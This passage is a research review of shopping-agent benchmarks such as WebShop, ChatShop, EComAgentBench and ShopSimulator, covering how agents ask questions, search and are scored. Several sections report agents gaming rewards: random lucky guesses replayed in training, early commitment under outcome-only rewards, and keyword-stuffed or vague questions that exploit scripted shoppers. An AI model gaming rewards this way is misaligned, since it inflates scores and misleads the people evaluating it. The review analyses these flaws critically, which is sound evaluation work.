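Trained agents now finish in very few actions. In *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), training raised the success rate from 37% to over 85% and reduced the average number of actions from over seven to around four, out of 50 allowed. A purchase with one option takes four actions: search, open a product, choose the option and buy. Looking at a second product would take at least two more, so on average this agent can hardly have been comparing products. Its success rate is still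 one of the highest reported.

Models not trained on WebShop have had inconsistent scores. The study of graph-based training found that Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, succeeded only 17.2% of the time. *HarnessX* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B, from the same family but with about one fortieth of the parameters, solved 36% of 100 tasks when given two attempts at each. After a program repeatedly revised the prompts, tools and other software around the models, without retraining them, Qwen3.5-9B rose to 49%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 60% to 76%, and GPT-5.4 from 55% to 73%. These scores are probably too high because they are the best from several rounds of revision on the same 100 tasks. But they suggest that a low score may reflect a poor setup more than an inability to find things out.

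| Study | Model | Trained on WebShop | Attempts per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* | Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 1 | Over 85% |
| *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 1 | 78.3% |
| Tang, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes | 1 | 75.1% |
| *HarnessX* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 2 | 76% |
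| *HarnessX* | GPT-5.4 | No | 2 | 73% |
| *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | Qwen3.5-397B | No | 1 | 17.2% |

The studies differ in their prompts, step limits and possibly catalogues, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods. The models that were not trained on WebShop are also no longer the strongest available.

### Claims of better exploration

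Two recent papers use WebShop to support claims about exploration. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalise an agent during training whenever an action leads to an observation it has already seen in the same attempt. The penalty is one fortieth of the reward for success. The idea is that an agent learns nothing from repetition, so the penalty should push it towards new information.

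This works well in ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household chores and must find objects. Compared with GiGPO, repetitive actions fell from 45.3% to 11.5% of all steps, and the average attempt shrank from 32 steps to 22. In WebShop, repetitive actions fell only from 43.3% to 40.8%, and attempts from 5.5 steps to 5.2, yet the success rate rose from 65.0% to 78.3%. Such a small change in behaviour seems unlikely to explain a gain of 13 percentage points.

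The comparison has other weaknesses. Dupty and colleagues took the 65.0% from the GiGPO paper instead of measuring it under their own conditions. Their controlled experiment, which trains otherwise identical agents with and without the penalty, covers only ALFWorld. The penalty may also discourage a useful kind of exploration in WebShop. To compare two products, an agent normally has to return to a list of results it has already seen, as the worker shopping for a pillow cover did. If the list is unchanged, the agent is penalized for going back.

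Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, allow up to three attempts at each task. If the agent fails, it is told so, writes a reflection on what went wrong and starts again. Training gives the first attempt credit for later successes, with a success on the second attempt counting 60% towards the first. This should encourage the agent to use an early attempt to learn something, even at the risk of failing.

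With one attempt, their agent succeeded in WebShop 67.8% of the time, compared with 73.4% for an agent trained with GiGPO. With three attempts, their agent reached 89.1% and the GiGPO agent 75.2%, a lead of about 14 points. (The paper's abstract gives 19, which is the figure for the game Minesweeper.) Their agent had clearly learned to make use of a failure, since its second attempt succeeded on about half of the tasks it had failed at first, compared with about one in twenty for the GiGPO agent.

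It is less clear that the agent had learned to seek information. The example instruction asks for non-slip loafers in the colour "1877blue", size 11.5, for under 70 dollars, so the shopper has already stated the requirements exactly. The failed purchase reveals only that WebShop's scoring program gave it less than full marks. This can help an agent that forgot to choose a size or bought the wrong pair, but a real shopper could provide the same information only by receiving the loafers and sending them back.

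Jiang and colleagues also find that the agent's action sequences are more varied after their training than after ordinary reinforcement learning. But variety alone is weak evidence of exploration, because the untrained model produced the most varied sequences and, with a plain prompt, succeeded on only 1.4% of WebShop tasks at the first attempt.

A simpler program could use the same signal to buy the ranker's second choice if the first failed, and then its third. The program's success rate would rise without any new strategy for gathering information. Jiang and colleagues' main results do not include this comparison, so they cannot show how much of the 14-point lead comes from exploration and how much from repeated guesses.

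## ChatShop: hiding the details and adding a shopper to ask

A WebShop instruction contains nearly everything the agent needs, so one search and a ranking model largely solve the benchmark. Chen and colleagues therefore cut most of each instruction and gave the missing details to a simulated shopper whom the agent can question. The resulting benchmark, ChatShop, keeps WebShop's catalogue, search engine and reward formula.

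### The redesign

Chen and colleagues took 1,500 WebShop instructions and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to a type of product. "I want a noise cancelling cosycost usb microphone" became "microphone". The agent still gets the price limit. The average instruction shrank from 15.1 words to 2.3.

Another GPT-3.5 model plays the shopper. Its prompt contains the target product's title and the attributes and options the product must have. The shopper may not name the product and must answer in fewer than five words. A program cuts off any reply after ten tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. These limits keep the shopper from giving the product away in a single reply. After five questions, it refuses to answer more.

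The agent can search, ask a question, or end the session by selecting a product. It has no pages to click through. Each search shows the OpenAI models 20 products, with their titles, attributes and options. This makes it easier to check a product against a known requirement than in WebShop, which never labels the attributes for the agent. A new search removes the previous results from the agent's context to save space.

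The agent can search as often as it likes without penalty, because Chen and colleagues reason that modern search engines are fast and cheap, whereas every question takes up a person's time.

The shopper's five answers of up to four words each can total 20 words, and the shortening removed about 13 words from the average instruction. An agent could therefore recover most of the missing details by asking about the right things. It needs some knowledge of what the shop sells to work out which features distinguish the target from similar products. It also has to learn what this shopper can answer, because the shopper's prompt covers only a few features.

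In a sample session on a 2024 poster by Chen and colleagues, the agent knows only that the shopper wants sandals for under 140 dollars. It asks about colour, and the shopper says light blue. It then asks whether the sandals should be flat, and the shopper says yes. The agent searches for "light blue sandals", selects a result and earns a reward of 1. The original instruction was apparently for non-slip blue sandals in size 5.5. If so, the agent earned full marks without asking about the size or the sole. The agent doesn't click on a size when it selects a product, so the program may give credit for any product that comes in the right size.

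### Asking a question or showing a product

Chen and colleagues also tested having the agent show the shopper a product instead of asking a question. The shopper then comments on how the product compares with the target.

Showing the shopper products worked much less well than asking open questions. With open questions, GPT-3.5 reached an average score of 68.2 under the best of several prompting strategies. By showing products, it reached at most 51.6, only a little better than the 43.4 it scored without consulting the shopper.

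The short replies are probably part of the reason. If the agent shows a brown sandal with a heel, a four-word reply can mention the colour or the heel but has little room for both, and "wrong colour" doesn't reveal the right colour. An open question lets the agent choose which feature to ask about, and the answer usually gives its value.

ChatShop's shopper also doesn't need to see examples, because its preferences are already set. Real shoppers often need them. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), all 25 participants in a simulated sweater-shopping task asked for examples or an explanation of at least one feature. Showing products may therefore be more useful in a real shop than it was in ChatShop.

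### Results in 2024

Chen and colleagues tested the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with CodeLlama, an open model. Each score is an average over 100 sessions. All three models are now long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

In the simplest condition, the agent decides when to search, ask or select. In the second, it must search once, ask all five questions and then select a product. In the third, it must alternate questions and searches until it has no questions left, and then it may search again or select. The researchers ran each condition with and without ReAct, which prompts the agent to write out its reasoning before each action and, in ChatShop, to summarise what it has learned so far.

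| Condition | CodeLlama | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product type and price only, no questions (floor) | 34.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Free to ask | – | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Free to ask, with ReAct | – | 62.7 | 59.2 |
| Must ask all five questions after one search | 25.6 | 63.7 | 63.0 |
| Must ask all five questions after one search, with ReAct | 29.4 | 61.3 | 66.3 |
| Must alternate questions and searches | 18.8 | 64.3 | 60.5 |
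| Must alternate questions and searches, with ReAct | 28.9 | 68.2 | 68.1 |
| Full instruction, no questions (ceiling) | 64.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

Hiding the details lowered every model's score by at least 30 points, so there was plenty to find out. But when GPT-4 could ask questions, it gained only 0.9 points, about 3% of the gap between floor and ceiling. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse when it could ask than when it could not. The prompt told both models to keep asking until "the user's criteria clearly match a single product", but they often settled on a product too early.

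With forced alternation and ReAct, GPT-4 closed about 62% of its gap and GPT-3.5 about 76%. Their scores were nearly the same, and GPT-3.5 closed a larger share mainly because its ceiling is lower.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a stronger model is not always better at seeking information, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-3.5's best score is only 0.1 points above GPT-4's, and GPT-4 was five points ahead when both used ReAct and had to ask all five questions. In such small samples, differences of this size could be due to chance. The table does show that GPT-4's four-point advantage with full instructions did not reliably carry over to sessions in which it had to ask questions.

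### Willingness to ask and skill in asking

An agent that scores badly in ChatShop may be asking too few questions, asking the wrong ones, or using the answers poorly. Comparing the conditions helps separate these causes.

Without ReAct, forcing GPT-4 to ask all five questions raised its score from 49.7 to 63.0. The same model wrote the questions in both conditions, so it could already ask useful ones, and a good part of its failure came from stopping too soon.

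ReAct seems to work partly by making agents more likely to ask questions. It added 22 points to GPT-3.5's score when the model was free to ask, but only about two when it could not ask, and it slightly lowered the score when the model had to ask all five questions after one search. The paper doesn't report how many questions the agents asked in each condition, which would confirm or rule out this explanation. Reasoning also raised GPT-4's score by nearly eight points when the model had to alternate questions and searches, perhaps because it had to turn each answer into a new query.

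By contrast, requiring CodeLlama to ask questions lowered its score from 34.3 to 25.6, and to 18.8 when it also had to keep searching. More questions help only if the agent can use the answers. CodeLlama could not, and the longer conversation apparently confused it. It also saw only five products per search, because it was slow and handled long texts poorly.

Even the best agents remained 8 to 12 points below their ceilings. One session with GPT-4 shows how an agent can waste questions. The target was a long-sleeved men's shirt in light lavender, with a 20-inch neck, a 34-inch sleeve and a "big" fit. The agent asked about sleeve length, gender, colour, pattern and neckline, but never about size. WebShop's formula rewards the listed attributes and options, so the answers about pattern and neckline could not raise the score directly, though they might have helped the agent find the right shirt.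 When the agent asked about pattern, it offered "cashew nut print or map print", presumably copied from shirts in the search results.

In another sample session, about hair chalk, the agent used its last question to ask whether the shopper wanted a particular brand or "any additional attribute". The shopper replied that the chalk should be non-toxic and easy to clean. Both look like attributes from WebShop's scoring list, so one vague question revealed two requirements. An agent that opened every session with that question might do well without knowing anything about the product. Tang and colleagues' simulated operator refuses such questions for this reason, whereas ChatShop relies on its five-word limit.

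Forcing an agent to ask questions is useful for diagnosis, and researchers later did the same in web search, but an agent that always asks five questions isn't being strategic. The policy suits ChatShop because every request is underspecified and the first five questions carry no penalty, so an agent never has to recognise that it already knows enough.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, built a shopping test in which it does. A customer refers to an object in a shop, for example by asking what size "that jacket" is, and the agent must work out which one they mean. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. If two jackets are equally likely, guessing has an expected reward of 0, while asking a question that identifies the right one and then answering earns 0.9. If only one jacket fits, answering at once earns 1 and asking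 first earns 0.9. About two thirds of the training cases need no question, so an agent that always asks loses points.

The method separates deciding whether to ask from wording the question. At each turn, a fixed language model writes one question and one answer, and a small trained component picks between them. This system chose the right number of questions more consistently than two methods that also retrain the question-writing model. An agent can evidently get better at deciding when to ask even if its questions stay the same.

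### Replacing the simulated shopper with people

A simulated shopper is useful only if agents perform about as well with it as they would with people. Chen and colleagues recruited eight university students to play the shopper in 100 sessions, 50 with a GPT-3.5 agent and 50 with a GPT-4 agent. The students could see the target's details and had to keep their answers short. Sessions lasted two and a half minutes on average. Both agents had to alternate between asking questions and searching, but only GPT-3.5 used ReAct, because GPT-4 was too slow with it.

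| Agent | Average score with the simulated shopper | Average score with students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, with ReAct | 59.0 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4, without ReAct | 62.8 | 63.4 |

GPT-4 leads with both kinds of shopper, but the scores are very close. The researchers had also revised the prompts, telling the agents not to ask about price and to avoid vague questions. The same GPT-3.5 strategy scored 68.2 in the earlier experiment, so the new wording may have lowered its score by about nine points. That difference is larger than any between the two models in this study, which is another reason not to conclude much from which model is ahead.

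In the end-to-end sessions, an agent may ask the simulated shopper different questions than it asks a student. To compare the answers alone, Chen and colleagues also asked the simulated shopper the 500 questions that the students had answered. GPT-4 then condensed the answers from each session into a search query. The first five results included a hit (presumably a product that earns full marks) 42% of the time with the students' answers and 43% with the simulated ones.

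The simulated shopper was somewhat more precise. A student called the light lavender shirt "pink", a word that also appeared in the option's name, while the program gave the exact shade. When the agent asked whether the shirt should have a V-neck or a crew neck, the student didn't know, but the program replied that it had to have a point collar.

Larger studies of customer-service agents have found less agreement. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people role-play the customers in τ-bench and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, partly because they volunteered more information and were more patient with its mistakes. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues,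 2026) found that changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate on retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

ChatShop probably avoids some of these problems because its rules give the shopper little freedom. A simulated customer in τ-bench can give a name, an email address and an order number in its first message, whereas ChatShop limits both simulated and human shoppers to a few words at a time. But the study had only 50 sessions per score, so it could easily have missed a difference of several points. It is also stronger evidence for using ChatShop's simulated shopper than for using simulated users in general.

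### How sessions fail

Chen and colleagues sorted the failed sessions by cause. In *reversion*, the agent loses track of a requirement the shopper has already given. In *misinterpretation*, it misunderstands one. In *insufficient information gathering*, it selects a product before it knows enough. Other sessions fail because the agent repeats a question or a search, or because the shopper misleads it with an inconsistent or unclear answer.

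The most common errors were misinterpretation, reversion and insufficient information gathering. Only the last is a failure to ask. Better questions alone would not have prevented the other two, in which the agent receives the information and then misreads or forgets it. Both the students and the simulated shopper rarely gave misleading answers, and the overall pattern of errors was similar with either.

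These labels are less certain than the scores. GPT-4 assigned them after reading the conversation, the selected product, the target and a breakdown of the reward, and could give a session several. The researchers checked only a small subset by hand. It can be hard to tell whether an agent forgot that the shopper wanted blue or never understood that blue was a requirement. The agent whose failures GPT-4 was judging was also built on GPT-4.

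### Training on lucky guesses

One way to help agents that ask too few questions on their own is to train them by reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues tried this in a much simpler version of ChatShop called ChatShopBin. The agent sees a short list of product descriptions, apparently five, with no instruction. It asks whether the target has a feature named by a single word, such as "blue", and the shopper answers yes or no. The agent loses 1 point for each question, earns 5 for selecting the right product, and loses 3 for selecting a wrong one.

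The agent must discover that the shopper recognises only words within a certain range of lengths and answers no to all others. A "no" may therefore mean that the product lacks the feature or that the word was too long or too short.

The agents eventually found the right product almost every time, with an average reward of about 2, but training was slow and unstable. One cause was that an agent could pick a product at random and be right one time in five. The average reward for such a guess is negative, (0.2 × 5) − (0.8 × 3) = −1.4, but a correct guess earns a higher reward than any careful session because it avoids the penalty for asking questions. The training program drew half of its examples from the attempts with the highest rewards, so early on it kept replaying lucky guesses. The agent could learn nothing from these, because it had no reason to pick that product over the others.

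The other difficulty was that the reward came only at the end, so a good question followed by a bad choice earned no credit. The researchers therefore added a bonus for questions that narrowed down the list, using potential-based reward shaping, which rewards progress at each step without changing which strategy is best overall. To measure progress despite the shopper's quirk, they trained a second model to predict which products the answers had ruled out. With the bonus, training became fast and stable.

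The same problem appears in recent work with language models. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a medical model on three simulated tasks, including the diagnosis of acute illness. When they rewarded only the outcome, the average reward often rose while the agent learned to commit too early, sometimes after a single question. Adding a reward for questions that reduced uncertainty improved diagnosis in all three training runs. In a dosing task, however, too much of this reward made the agent ask more than it needed to.

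A bonus for reducing uncertainty can also reward a question whose answer makes no difference, like the one about whether the cable is a present. *InfoPO* (2026) instead rewards a question according to how much its answer changes the agent's next action. This is closer to the value of information, though the new action may be no better. Khebour and Krishnaswamy leave information gain out of the reward. Their system is given an estimate of how much each question should narrow the list, but learns from the final reward whether asking was worthwhile.

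### What the score leaves out

ChatShop's shopper has an exact product in mind, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then gave the same tasks to language models playing those people. The models usually matched the people's decisions on whether to buy, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. When a shopper has no set target, many different purchases may be reasonable. ChatShop tests whether an agent can draw out an existing preference, whereas some later tests use shoppers who have not yet formed one.

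The lack of a penalty for searching matters less in ChatShop than in WebShop, because searching can't reveal that this shopper wants light blue. A script that reads every result still can't tell which product to choose. But the score gives an agent no reason to search efficiently, so ChatShop tests strategy only in the questions an agent asks the shopper.

It doesn't test even that very closely, because the reward doesn't depend on how the agent reached a successful purchase. One well-chosen question earns the same as five clumsy ones. Chen and colleagues suggest penalising uninformative questions or adjusting the number allowed to the difficulty of the session. Either change would help, as would including a few requests that need no questions.

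WebShop's partial credit is a further weakness. The original request for sandals contained one attribute (non-slip), two options (blue and size 5.5) and a price limit. Any pair of sandals within the price limit earns at least a quarter of the marks, and one that is also non-slip and the right size earns three quarters, even if it is red. An agent can therefore do fairly well while knowing only the product type and price, and GPT-4 scored 48.8 that way. Word matching can also reject a suitable product, so *AcCoRD* (2026), a later test set in WebShop, uses a language model to judge the match.

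The high floor leaves only about 31 points between knowing almost nothing and knowing everything. A three-point error in a single score would therefore add or remove about ten percentage points from the share of the gap closed, so the difference between GPT-4's 62% and GPT-3.5's 76% is not very reliable. Success rates would probably have had a lower floor, since Yao and colleagues' rule baseline in WebShop had a success rate far below its average score. Chen and colleagues report only average rewards for ChatShop, so it is unclear how often asking led to exactly the right purchase and how often it led only to a closer match.

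## EComAgentBench and ShopSimulator: requirements split between request, profile and conversation

Several recent shopping benchmarks are harder than WebShop but still state nearly everything the agent needs at the start. *ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) had agents apply vouchers, keep to a budget or find one seller who stocks several items. GPT-4.1 did best of the 17 models tested, with a success rate of 48.2%. *DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took real shopping queries and added product features, search filters and sorting rules until the average query was over three times as long as a WebShop instruction. No agent succeeded more than 32% of the time. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) spread 91 tasks over four simulated shops. Most tasks name the product or its features. Some are vague, such as a request for compact keyboards suited to working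 remotely with a laptop, and the agent must interpret the wording itself. A low score on these tests can come from poor searching, arithmetic or reading. It is weak evidence of whether an agent knows when to ask the shopper a question, because the agent cannot ask one.

Like ChatShop, EComAgentBench and ShopSimulator, both from 2026, hide some requirements and let the agent ask about them. They also add a customer profile, so the agent has to combine information from several sources.

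### Ten requirements in three places

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) has 662 tasks built from 21.4 million reviews and a catalogue of 3.7 million Amazon products, mostly electronics and related goods. Each task has about ten requirements. On average, six are in the shopper's request, two are in a saved profile that the agent must open with a tool, and two are revealed only if the agent asks. The agent may take up to 100 steps and ask up to ten questions, and must then recommend exactly one product. The recommendation is correct if it is the product the task was built around or if it meets every requirement. Each requirement is labelled with its source, so researchers can trace a failure to the request, the profile or the conversation.

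The agent must call a tool to see the profile, so it has to decide to look. *AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) also tests personal preferences, but it gives the agent a description of the shopper at the start.

In one EComAgentBench task, the shopper asks for a wireless charger that holds the phone standing up or lying down and has an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", a roundabout description of micro USB. The profile adds that the charger should be black and work with smartphones. The shopper mentions the last two requirements, an average rating of at least 3.5 stars and USB connectivity, only in conversation.

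This shopper is a program, not a language model. It looks for certain words in the agent's question and returns a prewritten answer. Words such as "rating", "stars" and "reviews" trigger the answer about the rating requirement, and words such as "plug", "port" and "cable" trigger the one about the USB requirement. If the question contains none of the listed words, the reply expresses uncertainty and suggests asking about something more specific.

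### Asking at once or hardly at all

Du and colleagues tested seven models. The last three columns of the table show the share of requirements from each source that the recommended products met.

| Model | Correct | Finished | Searches per task | Questions per task | Request | Profile | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 84.6% | 16.8 | 0.3 | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% |
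| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 99.4% | 7.1 | 3.8 | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 88.7% | 14.6 | 0.5 | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 97.7% | 7.6 | 2.6 | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.6% | 95.6% | 15.3 | 1.4 | 83.5% | 57.3% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 100% | 4.6 | 3.1 | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5% | 100% | 6.8 | 2.0 | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% |

Every model met more of the visible requirements than of the hidden ones, but their approaches differed widely. Opus 4.6 searched about 17 times per task and asked the shopper questions in at most a fifth of tasks, although its prompt told it to ask them. When it did ask, it usually waited until about halfway through. GPT-5.4 asked in every task, almost immediately, and searched only seven times. Opus was correct more often, but 15% of its runs ended without a recommendation, while GPT-5.4 almost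 always made one.

GPT-5.4 gained surprisingly little from asking so many questions. It met 70.9% of the conversation requirements, only 2.3 percentage points more than Opus. Opus asked nothing in at least four fifths of tasks, so the shopper can have told it at most about a fifth of these requirements. The products it chose therefore met nearly half of all the conversation requirements without the shopper mentioning them.

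One reason is that the request often identifies the product by itself. The request for the charger also repeats an exact list of special features and the catalogue's entry for the operating system, "2-COIN", which is evidently an error in the listing. An agent that finds the product with these details automatically meets the hidden requirements. Du and colleagues report that 95.5% of correct recommendations were the product the task was built around. Other hidden requirements exclude few products. Most chargers on sale probably have at least 3.5 stars, so learning that the shopper wants this would seldom change the purchase. In both cases, asking about the hidden requirement has little or no value of information.

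GPT-5.4's successful run on the charger task shows that the score is only loosely connected to how well the agent asks questions. The agent asked whether the trapezoidal connector meant micro USB, whether the charger should use micro USB or USB-C, whether black was essential and whether the shopper wanted a stand. The program had no answer to any of these. The agent then asked whether reviews had to mention charging the phone standing up or lying down. The word "reviews" made the program reveal the rating requirement, which the agent had not asked about. The agent never learned of the USB requirement, but the charger it chose happened to meet that requirement, and the run counted as fully correct.

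Even when agents have the information, they often fail to use it. Almost every model opened the profile, yet GPT-5.4's products met only 69.8% of the requirements there, a slightly smaller share than for requirements from the conversation. Finding a product that satisfies ten requirements is hard, and an agent may give up some of them to satisfy others. A rough calculation from the published averages also suggests that asking in every task helped very little. If we leave out correct recommendations and assume that unfinished runs met no requirements, GPT-5.4's wrong choices met about 46% of the conversation requirements, and Opus's about 42%. This comparison is imperfect because the two models got different tasks wrong.

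The timing of the questions probably matters too. GPT-5.4 asked most of its questions before it had seen any products, so it could not base them on the features that separated the likely candidates. Opus had usually seen plenty of products by the time it could have asked a question, but it rarely asked one. In ChatShop, the best results came from alternating between questions and searches, which neither model did here.

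Much of the difficulty comes from inferring implied requirements and finding evidence in reviews, rather than from asking questions. When a request contained at most one requirement that was only implied, like the trapezoidal connector, the seven models were correct 51.8% of the time on average. With three or more, they were correct 27.2% of the time. Tasks with more requirements in total were no harder. The agents least often met requirements that they had to check in customer reviews. In 104 failures where the agent had found some review text for its chosen product, only 28 of the texts contained evidence for what the shopper wanted. The agents more often lacked evidence than failed to interpret it, which suggests a weakness in the searching and reading parts of exploration.

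EComAgentBench has no floor or ceiling in the sense used earlier, because Du and colleagues did not run the models with questions disabled or with every requirement stated. The source tags show where each unmet requirement was hidden, but not whether the agent had learned the requirements it met. However, the script records whether each hidden answer was revealed, so the researchers could calculate how often agents uncovered a requirement before meeting it.

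### ShopSimulator's four settings

*ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison, because it tests the same models on both complete and incomplete requests. The team, who work at Alibaba, built the shop from products on Taobao, the company's Chinese marketplace. The tests use about 24,000 of these products, with some 120 similar ones in each of the narrowest categories, so an agent cannot succeed just by finding the right kind of product.

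In the simplest setting, the agent receives a full request and has no one to talk to. In the second, the request leaves out long-term preferences, such as a favourite brand, which the agent receives in a profile. In the third, the agent gets only a vague opening request and has to find out the rest from a shopper played by a language model. The fourth combines the conversation with the profile. A purchase succeeds only if it matches the target on every requirement.

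| Model | Full request | Request and profile | Conversation | Conversation and profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 36.4% | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.3% | 32.2% | 38.3% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.3% | 29.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 17.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 38.9% | 57.3% | 35.5% | 34.4% |

Most of the 14 models that Wang and colleagues tested without further training did worse in conversation than with the full request. GPT-5's success rate fell by more than 11 percentage points. Only Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did better, with Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rising by eight points.

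If the shopper only supplied the missing details, Claude should have scored at most about 30%, its result with the full request. It scored 38%, so the conversation must have given it something that the full request did not. The longer limit of 40 steps, compared with 30 for a full request, may have helped a little, but a more likely explanation is that the shopper also comments on the products the agent proposes.

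Wang and colleagues classified errors only for Claude, so the reason for the opposite results remains uncertain. The conversation withholds details, which should hurt any agent, but it also adds a shopper who checks the agent's choice before the purchase. GPT-5 was the best at working from a full request, so withholding details could hurt it most. Its average score with partial credit also fell, from 63.9 to 54.9, so it was not just missing one last detail more often. Claude's rose from 61.2 to 65.0. Claude tended to buy hastily, and nearly 80% of its purchasing errors were purchases made without confirming the details or after the shopper had said no. An objection from the shopper can correct this habit if the agent heeds it.

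The fourth setting somewhat supports this explanation. The long-term preferences move from the request to the profile, so the shopper presumably cannot object when a product violates them. Claude's success rate fell to 25.4% in this setting. But DeepSeek-R1 does not fit the pattern, because adding the profile made almost no difference to it.

### A shopper who does the agent's work

The model playing the shopper has a specific purchase goal but starts with a vague version of it. Its instructions forbid it to volunteer details, but also require it to make sure the agent has every detail before the purchase and to refuse a purchase, with a simple reason, if any are missing. These rules conflict, because an agent that never asks about colour can propose black shoes, and the shopper then has grounds to object that they should be blue.

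A published session about badminton shoes goes much like this. The shopper opens by asking for a cushioned, hard-wearing and authentic pair, which is already fairly specific. The agent asks about budget, brand and size, and these are its only questions about what the shopper wants. It then proposes four pairs in turn:

| Proposed pair | What the shopper adds in reply |
|---|---|
| Li-Ning, black and white | Wants blue and white, and a wide fit |
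| Victor, wide, "Glacier Blue" | Wants white combined with blue, and a unisex model |
| Yonex SHB520WCR, wide, white and blue, unisex | Wants the SHB510WCR, and a guarantee of authenticity |
| Yonex SHB510WCR, wide, white and blue | Agrees to the purchase |

The agent never asked about colour, width or model, and learned all three from the shopper's objections. The third pair met every requirement in the original written request, as far as the session shows, but the shopper rejected it and named the exact model. That model number does not appear in the full request that other agents received. An agent can therefore get more information from a conversation than from the full request, which would also help explain how Claude beat its own ceiling.

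This shopper also largely decides when the agent stops. An agent doesn't need to judge whether it knows enough if the shopper won't let it buy too early. Proposing products worked poorly with ChatShop's terse shopper but can work well with this one. But the score doesn't show whether an agent chose its proposals for what they would reveal or offered whatever came up first.

Wang and colleagues found that errors by the shopper accounted for less than 8% of failures, but their count left out cases where the shopper gave too much away. It covered cases where the shopper added a wish, distorted the goal or ignored a question. They also looked only at failed sessions, and a shopper that gives too much away would mostly turn failures into successes.

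In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured this kind of help directly. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent in 375 customer-service tasks based on τ-bench and had seven models play the customer. The customers' most common fault was giving information before the agent had asked for it. In one telephone-support task, the customer began by stating his name and number, which the agent was supposed to request. Giving information early changed the agent's success rate by only about four points on average, and not always in the same direction. But in successful sessions, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer gave information early. A researcher who looked only at the reward would not notice that the agent had gathered less information, because the reward was the same.

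### What training changed

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, separately for each setting. They first trained it to imitate 6,000 successful sessions by GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning. In the conversational setting, its success rate rose from 6.5% to 35.5%, above GPT-5's 29.3%. Imitation alone raised it to 29.3%. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to only 22.3%, apparently because an agent that starts out so weak rarely completes a successful session to learn from.

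The choice of reward mattered too. Under WebShop's additive formula, the right sneakers in the wrong colour still earn 0.75. Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter formula that multiplies the scores for attributes, options and price, so the same sneakers earn nothing if colour is the only option requested. With reinforcement learning alone, the stricter formula raised success in conversation from 18.6% to 22.3%. An agent trained this way can't earn most of the reward while ignoring one kind of requirement, so it should have more reason to find out about all of them.

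The full training made the model a more reliable shopper, but it may not have asked better questions. The share of sessions that ended in a recommendation rose from 69% to 98%. The match on options such as size and colour rose from 9% to 43%, and on attributes from 37% to 66%. Better questions could have produced these gains, but so could better searching, more careful selection or closer attention to the shopper's objections. The model trained on full requests also improved, from 14.1% to 38.9%, without asking any questions. Wang and colleagues measured the length of sessions but not how often the trained model asked about something it did not know.

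Training with a shopper who corrects every mistake could also teach an agent to rely on corrections. Researchers could check this by testing the trained model with a shopper who answers questions but accepts any product offered.

### Scripted and model-played shoppers as measuring instruments

EComAgentBench's script always gives the same answer to the same question, so inconsistent answers from the shopper cannot explain a difference between two agents' scores. The script also gives information only when asked, and only the agent decides when to stop. These are advantages for a test of information seeking.

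The script's weakness is that it responds to words rather than meaning. Du and colleagues examined 651 questions clearly aimed at a requirement still hidden and found that 24 (3.7%) failed to bring out the answer. That rate is low, but it covers only questions about the two or so facts in the script. It leaves out other sensible questions, such as whether the trapezoidal connector was micro USB. A real shopper could have answered that at once, and the answer would have resolved the kind of implied requirement that the models found hardest. The script can also reveal too much, as when a question about reviews brought out the rating requirement. An agent trained on this benchmark might learn to pack its questions with likely keywords.

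A shopper played by a language model understands a question however the agent words it, but the result depends on which model plays the shopper. In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, switching only the customer model shifted the agent's average reward by 15.2 percentage points. On the retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 58.8% of the time with one customer model and 88.6% with another. A gap of eight or eleven points between two ShopSimulator settings looks less impressive by comparison, although Wang and colleagues used the same shopper for every agent.

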